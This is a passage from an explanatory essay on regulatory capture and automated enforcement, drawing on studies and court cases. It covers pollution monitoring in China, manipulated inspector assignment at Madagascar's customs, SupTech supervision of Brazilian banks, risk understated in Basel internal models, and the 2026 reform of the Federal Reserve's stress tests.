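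The researchers found 121 official documents from 72 cities that set out special measures near monitors, including limits on coal, dust control and traffic restrictions. Satellites were 10.1% less likely to detect industrial heat within 3 km of a monitor than in unmonitored areas. The air near monitors also became more humid, which fits reports that officials sprayed water there to reduce particle levels. The gap between monitored and unmonitored areas was larger in cities with a history of manipulating data, so some officials who could no longer alter the data seem to have reduced pollution around the monitors instead.

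The two studies reach different conclusions about citywide pollution, possibly because they made different comparisons. Axbard and Deng compared smaller cities with more or fewer monitors, whereas Yang and colleagues studied all three waves of automation and compared places near monitors with places farther away. Both results are consistent with the idea that a city with only one or two monitors can limit its cleanup to the areas around them, but each additional monitor leaves less of the city unmonitored.

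### Cotton in the samplers

Officials in Xi'an, a large city in north-west China, lowered the readings more crudely. A judgment summarised by InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law, concerns a station in the city's Chang'an district. A Wuhan company maintained the station under a contract with the environment ministry, which barred unauthorised people from entering. When the station moved in February 2016, Li Sen, the head of the district's monitoring unit, got hold of a key and memorised the password.

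Li and his subordinates then stuffed cotton into the devices that drew in air. Caixin's *Court Papers Reveal How Officials Faked Xi’an Air Pollution Readings* (2018) reports 28 acts of tampering in February and early March. Li testified that the director of the district's environmental bureau had ordered him "to do whatever it takes" to lower the readings. The group did not alter the software or the transmission, and the system accurately sent Beijing the measurements of filtered air.

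Comparison with neighbouring stations revealed the false readings. On the evening of 5 March, the Chang'an station's PM10 reading fell by 41% in three hours, from 361 to 213, while the average at nearby stations rose by 14%. The national monitoring centre noticed the low figures in an audit and uncovered the fraud. Two of the men deleted surveillance footage but were still convicted. A court sentenced seven people from two Xi'an districts, including both bureau chiefs, to between 15 and 22 months in prison.

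By the time of the audit, the ministry had already published the false hourly readings and used them in its rankings of 74 cities. The comparison with neighbouring stations worked only because those stations were more accurate. If officials had blocked every sampler in the area by a similar amount, no single station would have stood out. The case can't show how many subtler attempts went unnoticed.

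### Contracts for the monitoring companies

By November 2016, the ministry had transferred all the stations in the cities Axbard and Deng studied to private operators. It chose six companies nationally, gave each a scattered set of cities to discourage close local ties, and paid the operating costs itself. Axbard and Deng found that after the transfer, the readings matched satellite measurements more closely and each monitor had a larger effect on enforcement and pollution. They call this evidence suggestive because the way the transfer happened did not let them isolate its effect.

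But the operators also sold monitoring equipment and services that local governments could buy. Fisman and colleagues examined pairs of cities and companies that did business at some point between 2015 and 2018. After the reform, the chance that a city signed a contract in a given quarter with the company running its monitors rose by 16.6 percentage points relative to its chance of signing with the other companies. Before the reform, the overall rate was 12.5%. The increase appeared only in cities whose Communist Party secretary was 57 or younger and could still hope for promotion.

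Once a city had signed such a contract, its stations reported 3.3% to 5% less pollution, while satellite measurements showed no significant change. Fisman and colleagues infer an unspoken exchange of business for favourable readings. They have no direct evidence of a deal, but the timing supports their interpretation. If cities had been rewarding operators that were already lenient, reported pollution would have fallen before the contracts, and it did not. Like the lawful job offers in the theory of capture, the contracts are easy to justify and hard to prosecute.

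Factories within 15 km of a monitor also became less likely to receive an air-pollution penalty than those 30 to 45 km away. Most of that difference came from more penalties against the distant factories, which tended to be smaller and to pollute less, rather than from fewer penalties near the monitors.

The sizes of these responses are easier to judge side by side, although they measure different things.

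| Change | Estimated size | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
| Automation (Greenstone and colleagues) | 35% increase | Reported PM10 |
| Cleaning near monitors (Yang and colleagues) | 3.2% decrease relative to areas farther away | Actual pollution within 3 km |
| Contracts with operators (Fisman and colleagues) | 3.3% to 5% decrease | Reported pollution, in cities that signed contracts |
| Cotton in Chang'an (InforMEA) | 41% decrease in three hours | Reported PM10 at one station |

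Suppose automation raises a city's reported pollution from 100 to 135, and a contract with the operator then lowers it by 5%. The city now reports about 128, so most of the correction remains. On this evidence, some manipulation occurred after automation, but it was much smaller than the under-reporting that automation removed.

The comparison is less favourable for actual air quality, where the gains were smaller to begin with. Fisman and colleagues calculate that collusion cancelled 65% to 130% of the improvement in cities that signed contracts and had high pollution at the start. This figure is rough because they divide the shortfall in those cities by Axbard and Deng's estimate of the monitoring programme's effect in a different group of cities.

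### What carries over to markets

Air pollution is unusually easy to check. PM10 is a physical quantity, neighbouring stations measure much the same air, and satellites provide a second source of data that no mayor controls. The closest equivalent in a market is a record of trades, which an exchange creates as they happen. A bank's estimate of how many of its loans will fail is much harder to check, because the bank makes the estimate itself and nobody can observe the right answer at the time. Software that collected such estimates every hour would deliver them faster but would not verify them.

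Chinese regulators were wary of using automatic readings as evidence against polluters. In a 2016 letter, the ministry said that data collected on site took precedence over automatic online data in enforcement, according to Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site.

The monitors also automated only the supply of data. Officials still chose which factories to inspect and what penalties to impose, so the results are strong evidence for automating that step but little evidence about letting software select or decide cases.

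The monitors also succeeded because the central government, which controlled them, needed accurate local figures to judge city leaders and was willing to punish fraud. Days after the Xi'an verdict, Xinhua's *China to tighten environmental data fraud prevention and control* (2017) reported that the ministry would set up a system to prevent and punish data falsification. But the central government had also promised the public cleaner air by the end of 2017, which gave it a possible motive to make the national figures look better.

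The study by Greenstone and colleagues could not have ruled out manipulation by the central government, because it measures how reported pollution changed when control passed from the cities to the centre. If the true level is 150 and a city reports 100, an honest central government would publish 150 after automation, a jump of 50%. One that secretly reduced every reading by 10% would publish 135, and researchers would still find a jump of 35%. Nothing suggests that Beijing did this, but the jump alone would not reveal it.

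Comparing stations, which exposed the cotton in Chang'an, would not reveal a uniform reduction either, because no station would stand out from its neighbours. Satellites might also miss it, because they track changes in pollution better than its exact level on the ground. Detecting it would require ground instruments outside the central government's control.

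## Customs inspections in Madagascar

At Toamasina, Madagascar's main port, software assigned customs inspectors to shipments, a later step in enforcement than the data supply that China's monitors automated. The rules required random assignment so that nobody could arrange for a friendly inspector. From 2015 to 2017, however, many of the most heavily taxed shipments went to particular inspectors far more often than chance would explain. This case fits the theory of capture more closely than the Chinese case does, because private businesses gained from the arrangement and probably paid for it.

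### How the port assigned its inspectors

Customs provided 48% of Madagascar's tax revenue in 2019, and the port of Toamasina collected more than three-quarters of non-oil customs revenue. Only about 16 inspectors worked there at a time. Each oversaw about $17 million in revenue a year, or 1.3% of the country's total tax revenue, according to *Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2021).

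Inspectors earned roughly $11,000 a year, 21 times the country's income per head, and kept 5% to 20% of any fine they issued. Few seem to have feared losing this income for taking bribes, since only 6% of inspectors surveyed in 2017 believed customs punished unethical conduct. Only 23% thought their colleagues acted with integrity.

Importers seldom deal with inspectors themselves. They hire licensed brokers, who file the paperwork and handle any disputes with customs. In a typical half-year, 46 brokers were active at Toamasina, and each filed about 170 declarations. Many of them had worked in customs or hired people who had, and brokers and officials mixed socially in the small town. Some brokers charged importers a flat price per container with the tax included, so they could keep any tax they avoided.

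A broker registers a declaration in ASYCUDA, a United Nations customs program that more than 100 countries use. GasyNet, an outside company, scores the declaration for risk and recommends either a document check or a physical inspection. ASYCUDA then assigns the declaration to the logged-in inspector with the fewest waiting. The inspector can accept the declared value, raise it or record a fraud. The port manager can reassign a declaration, for instance when an inspector is ill.

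Faster inspectors finish their declarations sooner and so receive more of them, but an inspector's speed is unrelated to which broker files next. An inspector who handles 6% of the port's declarations over six months should therefore handle about 6% of each broker's.

### Finding the pairs that met too often

Chalendard and colleagues used this rule as a benchmark. If a broker files 173 declarations in six months and an inspector handles 6% of the port's declarations, the inspector should receive about 10 of the broker's. If she receives 35, her share is 20%, and the pair has an excess of 14 percentage points. The probability of that happening by chance is less than one in a million.

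Smaller excesses are harder to judge, so the researchers ran simulations. They drew 1,000 plausible sets of inspector working speeds and, for each set, randomly assigned every broker's declarations to inspectors 10,000 times. They flagged an inspector-broker pair only if its real count exceeded 99% of the simulated counts in at least 99% of the sets.

The test flagged an average of 23 of the 690 possible pairs in each half-year. Chance alone should have produced no more than about seven. The flagged pairs accounted for 4,661 of the 45,058 declarations in the sample, or 10%. A second method, which adjusted for working days and types of goods, gave almost the same figure. The test flagged almost no declarations where cheating would have been pointless: none of those for untaxed goods, and 1% of those from trusted importers whose shipments inspectors don't check.

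The 10% is still an imprecise measure of manipulation. It includes every declaration that a flagged pair shared, though in the example above, about 10 of the 35 would have reached the inspector anyway. It also misses any bribe that a broker paid after an honest random assignment. If all the inspectors had taken bribes on the same terms, brokers would have had no reason to prefer one, and the test would have found nothing.

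### How inspectors treated the flagged declarations

An odd pattern of assignments could be harmless, so the researchers examined the declarations themselves. Half of the flagged declarations were for shipments that should have yielded more than $20,000 in tax, compared with a quarter of the rest. Pairs with a larger excess tended to have declarations with higher tax rates, higher risk scores, and declared prices further below the usual price for the same goods.

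Such declarations received less scrutiny, although they called for more. For every ten percentage points of excess, clearance was about four hours faster. The chance that the inspector recorded a fraud was 2.8 percentage points lower, against an average of 8%, and inspectors also added less to the tax bill. These results compare how the same inspector handled favoured brokers and others, so an inspector's general carelessness can't explain them. The researchers also tested heavy workloads, night shifts and an inspector's familiarity with a broker, and none of these explained the results.

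The port manager's reassignments provided another check. When he took a declaration away from an inspector who handled its broker's declarations too often, the new inspector tended to find more fraud and add more tax. Findings of fraud did not rise when he reassigned a declaration to such an inspector.

### The inference of bribery

Chalendard and colleagues never observed a bribe. They infer that brokers paid IT staff, the port manager or both to send declarations to a chosen inspector, who then let the goods through cheaply in return for a share of the savings.

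The evidence against the IT department is stronger than the evidence against the port manager. The software's initial assignments were already far from random, and 9.9% of declarations went to flagged pairs before the manager intervened. He reassigned only 6% of declarations, though his changes made the pattern slightly worse. An outside auditor found that staff were using the system's administrator account several times a day. That account can override basic settings and is normally used for only a few major changes a year. The auditor also noticed long queues outside the office of the head of IT, who had no obvious reason to receive the public. One inspector complained, "I never get the good declarations." When the researchers showed the port manager their analysis, he acknowledged that manipulation was common.

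None of this reveals who started the scheme or how the participants divided the money. It does make an innocent explanation hard to believe.

### The cost, and why nobody noticed

Importers paid an average of $11,423 in tax on each flagged declaration. The researchers estimated that they would have paid another $2,962, or 26% more, if inspectors had treated these declarations like the others. Since about one declaration in ten was flagged, the port's total tax revenue would have been 3% higher. *Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2023), the published version, also puts the loss at 3%. These figures depend on the researchers' estimate of the goods' true value, which they based on the prices that exporting countries reported.

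In a given half-year, the two inspectors responsible for the largest losses accounted for 55% of the total. The worst inspector cost the state about $677,000. If that inspector kept only a tenth of this, it would have equalled six years' salary, which no realistic pay rise could match. Inspectors who had been at the port longer were more likely to be involved, which fits Tirole's argument that secret deals depend on long relationships.

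The same inspectors looked like the port's best performers. The worst offender collected $6.5 million in tax in half a year, compared with an average of $4.8 million, because the most valuable shipments had been steered to that inspector. Since October 2016, the port's inspectors had worked under performance contracts that rewarded speed, fraud detection and revenue. Corrupt inspectors did well on speed and revenue, and the share of flagged declarations kept rising until late 2017.

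This scheme was a small part of the country's customs fraud. The World Bank's *Customs Reforms in Madagascar* estimates that fraud reduced customs revenue from goods other than oil by at least 30% in 2014. That figure is national and includes importers who deceived honest inspectors, so it isn't directly comparable with the 3%, but the gap is wide. The study also has no comparison with a port where brokers choose their inspectors openly, so it can't show how much corruption the compromised random rule still prevented.

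### Moving the choice outside customs

The researchers took their early results to Éric Rabenja, the director general of customs. He ordered audits, suspended the head of IT and punished some inspectors or pressed them to retire. According to the World Bank, customs transferred 6 of the port's 15 inspectors. On 18 November 2017, customs also handed the choice of inspector to GasyNet, which drew inspectors at random with its own software.

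GasyNet had ties to customs. According to Fjeldsted's *Madagascar trade*, the company began in 2006 as a partnership between the state, which held 30%, and the inspection company SGS, which held 70%. A fee on imports paid for its services, and part of the fee went to customs inspectors as a performance incentive. But its programmers did not work for the customs IT department, so a broker with an arrangement there could no longer use that arrangement to pick an inspector.

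Excess pairing fell almost to zero, and tax revenue per declaration rose. About four months later the pairing returned. GasyNet could draw an inspector only after it received an automatic message that a broker had registered a declaration, and customs IT staff still controlled that message. They switched it off for short periods. Any declaration that a broker filed during those periods stayed inside customs, where staff could send it to the old inspector.

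Over the year, the department withheld 1,275 of 17,736 declarations, or 7.2%, from GasyNet. Some were withheld only because of when the broker filed them. But the withheld declarations had tax rates 8.8 percentage points higher than the rest, and they went disproportionately to inspectors whom the same brokers had favoured before the reform. When GasyNet did assign declarations at random, brokers were paired with particular inspectors hardly more often than chance would predict, except during a period of strikes, and there was no sign of special treatment.

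| | Before the reform (January 2015 to November 2017) | With GasyNet (November 2017 to November 2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect declarations | 10% (flagged pairs) | 7.2% (withheld from GasyNet) |
| Tax lost per corrupt declaration | $2,962, or 26% of the tax paid | $11,223, or 130% of the tax paid |
| Loss as a share of all tax in the sample | 3% | 2.6% |

The reform appears to have recovered little of the money over the full year, even though it disrupted most of the pairing. One possible reason is that brokers saved the new method for their most profitable shipments. Chalendard and colleagues call the estimates crude, and the rise in the loss per declaration probably exaggerates any shift towards more profitable shipments, because the later figure covers only declarations that were both withheld and assigned to a favoured inspector, while the earlier one includes some honest assignments.

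### What the brokers were buying

Random assignment made it less useful to bribe an inspector in advance. With 16 equally fast inspectors, a broker who had bribed one of them could expect her to receive only one in 16 of the broker's declarations. If the broker also bribed the IT department, she would receive all of them. The department couldn't reduce anyone's tax bill, but brokers had reason to bribe it because its control of the software let it send their declarations to inspectors who could.

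The scheme therefore needed more accomplices than a simple bribe at the counter, which counts in favour of the software. But one office could supply the extra accomplice to every broker in the port. Under the formula for when bribing a controller is profitable, that office controlled a large gain and ran little risk of exposure until someone analysed the data.

Moving the draw to GasyNet didn't solve this problem, because customs staff could switch off the message giving the inspector's name without corrupting GasyNet or breaking into its software. The reform would have been stronger if the port had refused to release any goods without an inspector's name from GasyNet, since switching off the message would then have delayed the shipment instead of letting it bypass the draw.

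### The records that exposed the scheme

Software also made the scheme detectable. Customs recorded each declaration's broker, inspector, original value and final value, as well as any reassignment by the port manager. The researchers could compare these records with the pattern expected under random assignment. If brokers had been free to choose their inspectors, repeated pairings of the same broker and inspector might have reflected only habit.

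However, ASYCUDA, as Madagascar ran it, did not log which inspectors were connected at a given time or exactly when it assigned each declaration, so the researchers could not check whether each declaration went to the inspector with the shortest queue. They could identify suspicious pairs but not the particular declarations that someone had steered.

The second form of manipulation, withholding declarations from the draw, was easier to prove because GasyNet had a list of the declarations it had assigned and customs had a list of those it had cleared. Any declaration that appeared only on the customs list had bypassed the draw. Even so, the withholding was not discovered until November 2018, about eight months after the excess pairing had returned.

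Someone with authority also had to act on the findings. The World Bank's *Five operational lessons from new research on corruption in customs*, written by members of the research team, describes strikes, personal threats and intimidation by politically connected firms that had lost their privileges. The customs managers persisted with support from the finance ministry. A director general who was profiting from the scheme could have refused the researchers access to the data.

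### Better information for inspectors

Some of the same researchers tested whether inspectors would collect more tax if they knew more about the shipments. *Does Better Information Curb Customs Fraud?* (Chalendard, Duhaut and colleagues, 2020) first studies the detailed reports that GasyNet wrote on the likely value of a small number of high-risk shipments. Riskier shipments are more likely to receive a report, so simply comparing shipments with and without one would be misleading. The researchers therefore used differences between ports in how often shipments with the same risk score received a report. They estimated that a report raised the chance of a fraud finding by 21.7 percentage points and tax revenue by 5.2 points.

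The gain in tax was small relative to the undervaluation, since importers declared values that averaged 37% below those in the reports. Inspectors were also less likely to report fraud on shipments that should have yielded more than $10,000 in tax than on smaller shipments that were just as undervalued.

From October 2018 to February 2019, the team ran a randomised trial at ports across the country. Customs risk analysts wrote detailed comments on some randomly chosen high-risk declarations and marked others for later review of the inspector's work. Among declarations without a GasyNet report, the comments raised findings of fraud by 3.1 percentage points and tax revenue by 1 point. Only comments with specifics, such as prices or earlier transactions, made a difference. Inspectors who were warned of a later review scanned more cargo but didn't find more fraud or collect more tax.

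The warning may have failed partly because the trial coincided with a presidential election, and inspectors may have expected new managers who wouldn't follow up. The trial also couldn't measure whether some inspectors used the extra information to demand larger bribes. Still, the weak response on valuable shipments suggests that lack of information was not the main obstacle. Software that only advises inspectors leaves the decision to them, even when a broker has bribed them.

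### After the trial

According to Chalendard and colleagues, customs eventually used better IT infrastructure to stop the manipulation of assignments, and assignment by GasyNet became standard practice. The World Bank's case study reports that customs revenue doubled between 2014 and 2018. Much of that increase came with growth in the economy and prices, since revenue rose only from 4.9% to 5.7% of national income between 2014 and 2017.

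The reform lost political support after a new president took office in 2019, and the government replaced the director general and several other senior officers. Customs extended the performance contracts to more offices but weakened the monitoring and the threat of punishment. It also kept key members of the IT department, which the World Bank considered a risk to the system's integrity.

GasyNet still works with customs. Since 3 December 2026, their latest joint project has let importers download the certificates they need to register new vehicles (L'Express de Madagascar, *VÉHICULES NEUFS*, 2026).

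## Bank supervision by software in Brazil and by risk models in Europe and the United States

A bank supervisor can't observe in advance whether a borrower will repay a loan, whereas a customs inspector can open a container and compare the goods with the paperwork. Supervisors and banks both rely on estimates, which often come from models, so whoever writes the model influences how risky a bank appears to be.

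In many countries, these estimates also help determine how much capital a bank needs. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its shareholders, and it absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. Shareholders tend to want less of it, because the same profit then means a higher return. Governments require more than banks would choose, because deposit insurance and possible bailouts leave the public with part of the risk.

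In the three arrangements below, banks supply most of the data, but different parties write the model and can see how it works.

| Arrangement | Who writes the model | Who can see it | What it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-warning software in Brazil | The central bank | The central bank | Which banks supervisors question |
| Internal risk models under the Basel rules | Each large bank | The bank and its supervisor | The bank's required capital |
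| American stress tests before the 2025–26 reforms | The Federal Reserve | Mainly the Federal Reserve | The bank's required capital |

### Early warnings at the Central Bank of Brazil

SupTech, short for supervisory technology, is software that financial authorities use to supervise firms and markets. The Bank of Spain uses it to find loans that banks may have wrongly classified as sound, and the central banks of Italy and Thailand use it to search board minutes for signs of risk. These examples come from *The disciplining effect of bank supervision* (Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik, 2025), which studies how banks responded to a SupTech system in Brazil. Peia's slides about the paper, also titled *The Disciplining Effect of Bank Supervision*, cite a 2024 survey in which 81% of 64 financial supervisors had at least one SupTech application.

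The Central Bank of Brazil has used its system since the end of 2010. Examiners visit each institution only every one to three years, and the software monitors the regular reports that institutions file in between. It compares an institution's current figures with its past figures, with those of similar institutions, and with each other. The exact rules are confidential, but Degryse and colleagues give hypothetical examples. A bank might trigger an alert if its capital fell quickly, even if it remained above the legal minimum. It might also trigger one if its profits dropped while those of similar banks in the region held steady, or if the deposits its branches reported didn't add up to the parent bank's total.

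An alert has no direct consequence for the bank. Analysts in a monitoring department describe the concern and pass it to one of three supervisory departments, whose staff gather more information and choose a response, such as sending an email or visiting the bank. Half of the institutions resolved the problem within 25 days.

The study covered 1,285 lenders to companies, including some that are not banks. Between 2010 and 2022, supervisors contacted 204 of them at least once after an alert. The researchers compared changes in these lenders' accounts after the contact with changes in other lenders' accounts over the same period. If bad loans rose from 3% to 3.6% of assets at a contacted lender and stayed at 3% elsewhere, the researchers would attribute the 0.6-point increase to the contact.

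Contacted banks reported about 20% more bad loans and set aside about 20% more money for expected losses, though their borrowers had probably not suddenly become less reliable. The banks also lowered the credit ratings of their riskiest borrowers toward the ratings other banks gave the same companies, which suggests that they had been understating their risks. The changes appeared almost at once and faded after 15 to 18 months.

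The banks also became stricter with companies that were behind on their payments, cutting their credit by 3% to 5% relative to other borrowers, raising their interest rates by about 9% and shortening their loans by about 17%. Total lending did not fall. The companies that lost credit could not fully replace it elsewhere, and employment and revenue fell by around 1% at those that relied more on the contacted banks.

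The contacts carried no fine, publicity or demand for more capital. Degryse and colleagues conclude that banks changed their behaviour because they learned what supervisors wanted and how much supervisors could find out. Other banks in the same municipality also reported 12% more bad loans, although supervisors had not contacted them. The effect was concentrated among banks in cities without a regional office of the central bank, where managers may have thought that nobody was watching closely.

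It also depended on the supervisors' experience, since most of the change followed contacts from more experienced teams. Traditional inspections seem to have a stronger effect. Degryse and colleagues cite two studies in which on-site inspections led banks to cut credit to unproductive borrowers by 20% and 60%. Those inspectors could examine loans one by one, which is much more expensive than monitoring reports. The studies also covered other banking systems, so the effect sizes are only roughly comparable.

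Supervisors tended to contact banks that were larger, less profitable and had less capital, so the choice was not random. But the researchers found similar results when they compared contacted banks with banks that had looked similar beforehand, and they found no effect when they assigned false contact dates. This makes it fairly likely that the contacts caused the changes.

The study provides less evidence about capture. It covers only alerts that led to a supervisory action, so it can't show whether officials ignored alerts about well-connected banks. It also doesn't compare the system with human supervision of the same banks without software. Someone who wanted to protect a bank could still intervene after an alert or change the confidential rules that produce alerts. The software also depends on banks' own reports, so a bank that falsified its figures consistently could pass the checks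 for internal errors.

### How a bank's own estimate sets its capital

In Brazil the supervisor writes the model, but the Basel rules let large banks write their own. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets international standards for bank capital. Its first accord, Basel I, placed assets in a few broad categories and required the same capital for every loan in a category. Basel II, which Germany adopted in 2007, let banks with approved models base the capital for each loan on their own estimate of its risk.

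The main estimate is the *probability of default*, the chance that the borrower will fail to pay within the next year. In the advanced version of the rules, the bank also estimates the *loss given default*, the share of the loan it would lose if the borrower failed, and the amount the borrower would owe at that point. The Basel formula, which is public, converts the probability of default into the default rate to expect in a year so bad that it should come only once in a thousand years. In simplified form, the required capital as a share of the loan is

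capital = loss given default × (default rate in the very bad year − probability of default) × maturity adjustment.

The formula subtracts the ordinary probability of default because banks are supposed to cover expected losses separately. The maturity adjustment raises the requirement for longer loans.

Suppose a bank lends a company $100 million for three years and expects to lose 35% of the money if the company defaults. The table shows what happens if the bank reports a probability of default of 0.8% instead of 1.5%.

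| Step | Bank reports 1.5% | Bank reports 0.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Default rate in the very bad year | 16.9% | 12.6% |
| After subtracting the reported probability | 15.4% | 11.8% |
| After multiplying by the 35% loss | 5.4% | 4.1% |
| After the maturity adjustment (1.30 and 1.38) | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| Capital for the loan | $7.0 million | $5.7 million |

The lower estimate reduces the required capital by $1.3 million, or 19%, without making the borrower safer. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, put the reduction for a similar loan at about 20%.

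A supervisor would find it hard to prove the lower estimate wrong. Among 100 such companies, the first estimate implies an average of 1.5 defaults a year and the second 0.8. Chance can easily hide a difference that small. The supervisor needs data on many borrowers over several years, and a recession during those years would make even honest estimates look too low.

### The case for letting banks write the models

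A bank knows things about its borrowers that a government formula leaves out, such as whether a company has begun to pay its suppliers late. A flat capital requirement also encourages riskier lending. If a loan to a stable manufacturer and a loan to a struggling retailer need the same capital, the retailer's loan is more attractive because it pays more interest. The bank can therefore take more risk within the rules by choosing the riskiest loans in a category. A requirement that rises with risk weakens this incentive, provided the bank estimates the risk honestly.

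The alternative to internal models can therefore also be gamed. Closer human supervision would not necessarily remove the problem, because state and federal examiners in the United States have differed in how strictly they applied the same rating rules to the same banks.

The evidence from Germany partly supports the case for models. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) found that banks using their own models increased lending most to companies they rated relatively safe, as the rules intended. But these were also the companies whose risk the banks understated most.

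### German banks under their own models

Germany's phased introduction of Basel II made it possible to test whether banks changed their risk estimates when capital requirements depended on them. A large bank could not switch all its loans at once, because supervisors had to approve a model for each group of loans and often waited for more data. For several years, the same bank therefore had some loans whose capital requirements depended on its own estimates and others whose requirements did not.

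Behn and colleagues looked at companies that had borrowed from more than one such bank. Suppose a machine-tool maker has a loan from Bank A, whose model for such loans is approved, and another from Bank B, whose model is still awaiting approval. Both banks estimate the company's chance of defaulting within a year, and that chance doesn't depend on the terms of either loan. But only Bank A can reduce the capital it must hold by giving a lower estimate.

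For the same company in the same year, banks estimated a probability of default 22% to 29% lower when the estimate affected how much capital they had to hold. For a typical borrower, this reduced the required capital by 12.5% to 17.5%. Actual losses on these loans were no lower, and they tended to be higher in the aggregate figures.

The researchers also compared the banks' estimates with actual default rates. If banks had used the actual rates to calculate capital, they would have needed another €34.7 billion for these loans, an increase of 76%. Estimates that did not affect capital showed no similar bias. The sample runs until 2012 and includes a recession, but the gap appeared every year, so the financial crisis alone does not explain it.

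Banks seem to have known about the extra risk, because they charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they understated. The understatement was also larger at banks with little capital to spare, which gained the most from it, and where the rules gave banks more discretion. Ignorance alone would not explain this pattern.

However, banks' default estimates for existing customers barely changed when their loans moved to the new system. The problem was greater among new loans. In 2009, estimates for loans made in the year after the reform fell short of actual default rates by about 0.8 percentage points more than estimates for loans made in the year before it. In 2010, the difference was about one point. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. For example, a loan officer may have less reason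 to record doubts about a borrower if doing so would raise the bank's capital requirement.

Supervisors had approved each of these models, but a large bank may have more than 100 of them, with thousands of parameters that need regular adjustment. Nothing in the study suggests that the supervisors knowingly helped the banks. The banks' control over the information was enough to prevent effective enforcement, which makes this case closer to capture than ordinary gaming is.

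The gains went mainly to large banks, because smaller ones could not justify the cost of building and certifying the models. Banks that adopted internal models increased their lending by about 9% relative to banks that didn't. Stigler expected established firms to seek this kind of advantage from regulation, though the study does not show that large banks had lobbied for the rules to gain it. *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022), the published version of the study, reports the same pattern of understated risk and gains for large banks.

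### American banks that shared the same loans

Large American loans allow a similar comparison, because several banks often lend to one company together. Plosser and Santos used supervisory data on 14,870 such loans between 2010 and 2013. The fifteen banks in the sample reported their estimates every quarter, so the researchers could compare each bank's estimate with the median for the same loan.

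The differences were large and persistent. One bank's estimates of the probability of default were on average 25% below the median, while another's were 69% above it. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risks, with a capital ratio one percentage point lower associated with an estimated probability of default 0.07 percentage points lower. Across loan portfolios, the gap in estimates between banks with low and high capital could reach one percentage point. For a typical loan, that could change *risk-weighted assets*, the total to which capital requirements apply, by 33%.

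The link with capital remained when Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself at different times, so lasting differences in banks' tolerance for risk don't explain it. The link was weaker for loans to publicly listed companies, where public information leaves banks less room for discretion. The estimates of banks with low capital also explained less of the interest they charged, so these banks probably had information that they left out of the estimates.

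The American study compared each bank's risk estimates with those of other banks, not with actual defaults, so it would miss a bias that all the banks shared. The German study partly addresses this limitation by using actual default rates. The published version of the American study, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018), again found that banks with less capital reported lower risks.

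The Basel formula is curved, so a small cut in the estimated probability of default saves more capital on a safe loan than on a risky one. Behn and colleagues therefore expected banks to understate risk more on safe loans. Plosser and Santos expected more bias on risky loans, because a bank would need a bigger cut there to save the same amount. Both teams found what they expected, so the shape of the formula can't establish a motive on its own. The comparisons between banks with different amounts of capital are better evidence.

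Plosser and Santos suggest penalties large enough to make honest reports worthwhile. They also warn that a bank that expects its estimates to be checked against other banks' may report what it thinks the others will report, instead of what it believes about the borrower. The estimates would then agree more closely without becoming more accurate. Basel III, the next version of the rules, kept internal models but added measures to limit the most obvious problems.

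### The Federal Reserve's stress tests

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, also uses models it writes itself. Each year it imagines a severe recession, with falling house prices and high unemployment, and estimates how much money each large bank would lose. It uses that estimate to set an extra capital requirement called the *stress capital buffer*. In simplified form, if a bank's capital would fall from 12% to 8.5% of its risk-weighted assets in the imagined recession, the bank must hold a buffer of 3.5 percentage points above the ordinary minimum.

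A bank can't reduce this requirement by making its risk estimates more optimistic, because the Federal Reserve estimates the losses with its own models. But for years the Federal Reserve did not publish the models in enough detail for banks to reproduce the results, so a bank whose requirement rose could not tell whether its loans had become riskier or the model was wrong.

Banks had long complained about the Federal Reserve's stress tests. Their complaint, as Hintze (2026) described it for the Global Association of Risk Professionals, was that opaque models produced volatile requirements. In December 2024, the Federal Reserve announced that it would revise the tests. The same month, industry groups representing banks such as JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs sued it for more transparency and a greater say in the rules, according to *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a report by Bao (2026) on the Chinese news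 site Wallstreetcn.

In October 2025, the Federal Reserve proposed to publish the models and invite comments on them. *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework* reports that the documents would include equations, variables, assumptions and the reasons for them. The Federal Reserve would also seek comments on each year's scenarios and any important change to a model, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025). Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, supported more openness but regretted that the board had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable".

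In February 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) kept existing stress capital buffers in place until 2027 so that it could calculate new ones with models that took the comments into account. Later that month, six trade groups, including the main bank lobbies and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, sent a joint response, published by SIFMA (2026), the securities industry's association. The 2026 test used models that the Federal Reserve (2026) described as largely unchanged.

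Two new provisions in the final rules came from the comments, according to *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms* (Campbell, 2026). The board approved the rules by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*).

Under the final rules, the Federal Reserve will invite comments every year on the scenarios and on important changes to the models. From 2028, it will base the buffer on the average of a bank's last two results. If a bank's result rises from 3% to 4%, its buffer will at first rise only to 3.5%. Averaging helps banks plan, but it delays half of the increase for a bank that has just taken on more risk. According to Bao, the Federal Reserve expects the changes to cut the yearly swings in capital requirements by about half without materially changing the overall level.

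Michael Barr, who cast the only vote against, warned that the changes would considerably weaken the tests and make banks less resilient. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official who now works for the advocacy group Better Markets, had a different objection. He thought the tests had become too empty to be used to set capital requirements, and that supervisors should use them more flexibly to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. All the large banks passed the 2026 test and then paid out more to shareholders than the previous record, set in 2019.

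This reform clearly meets one part of the two-part test for capture, industry influence, but whether it meets the other, harm to the public, is still disputed. Banks sued, submitted comments and got much of what they asked for. But they did so openly, and anyone subject to a requirement has a reasonable claim to know how the government calculates it. Whether the public loses will depend largely on how banks use the published models.

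### Secrecy, gaming and favours

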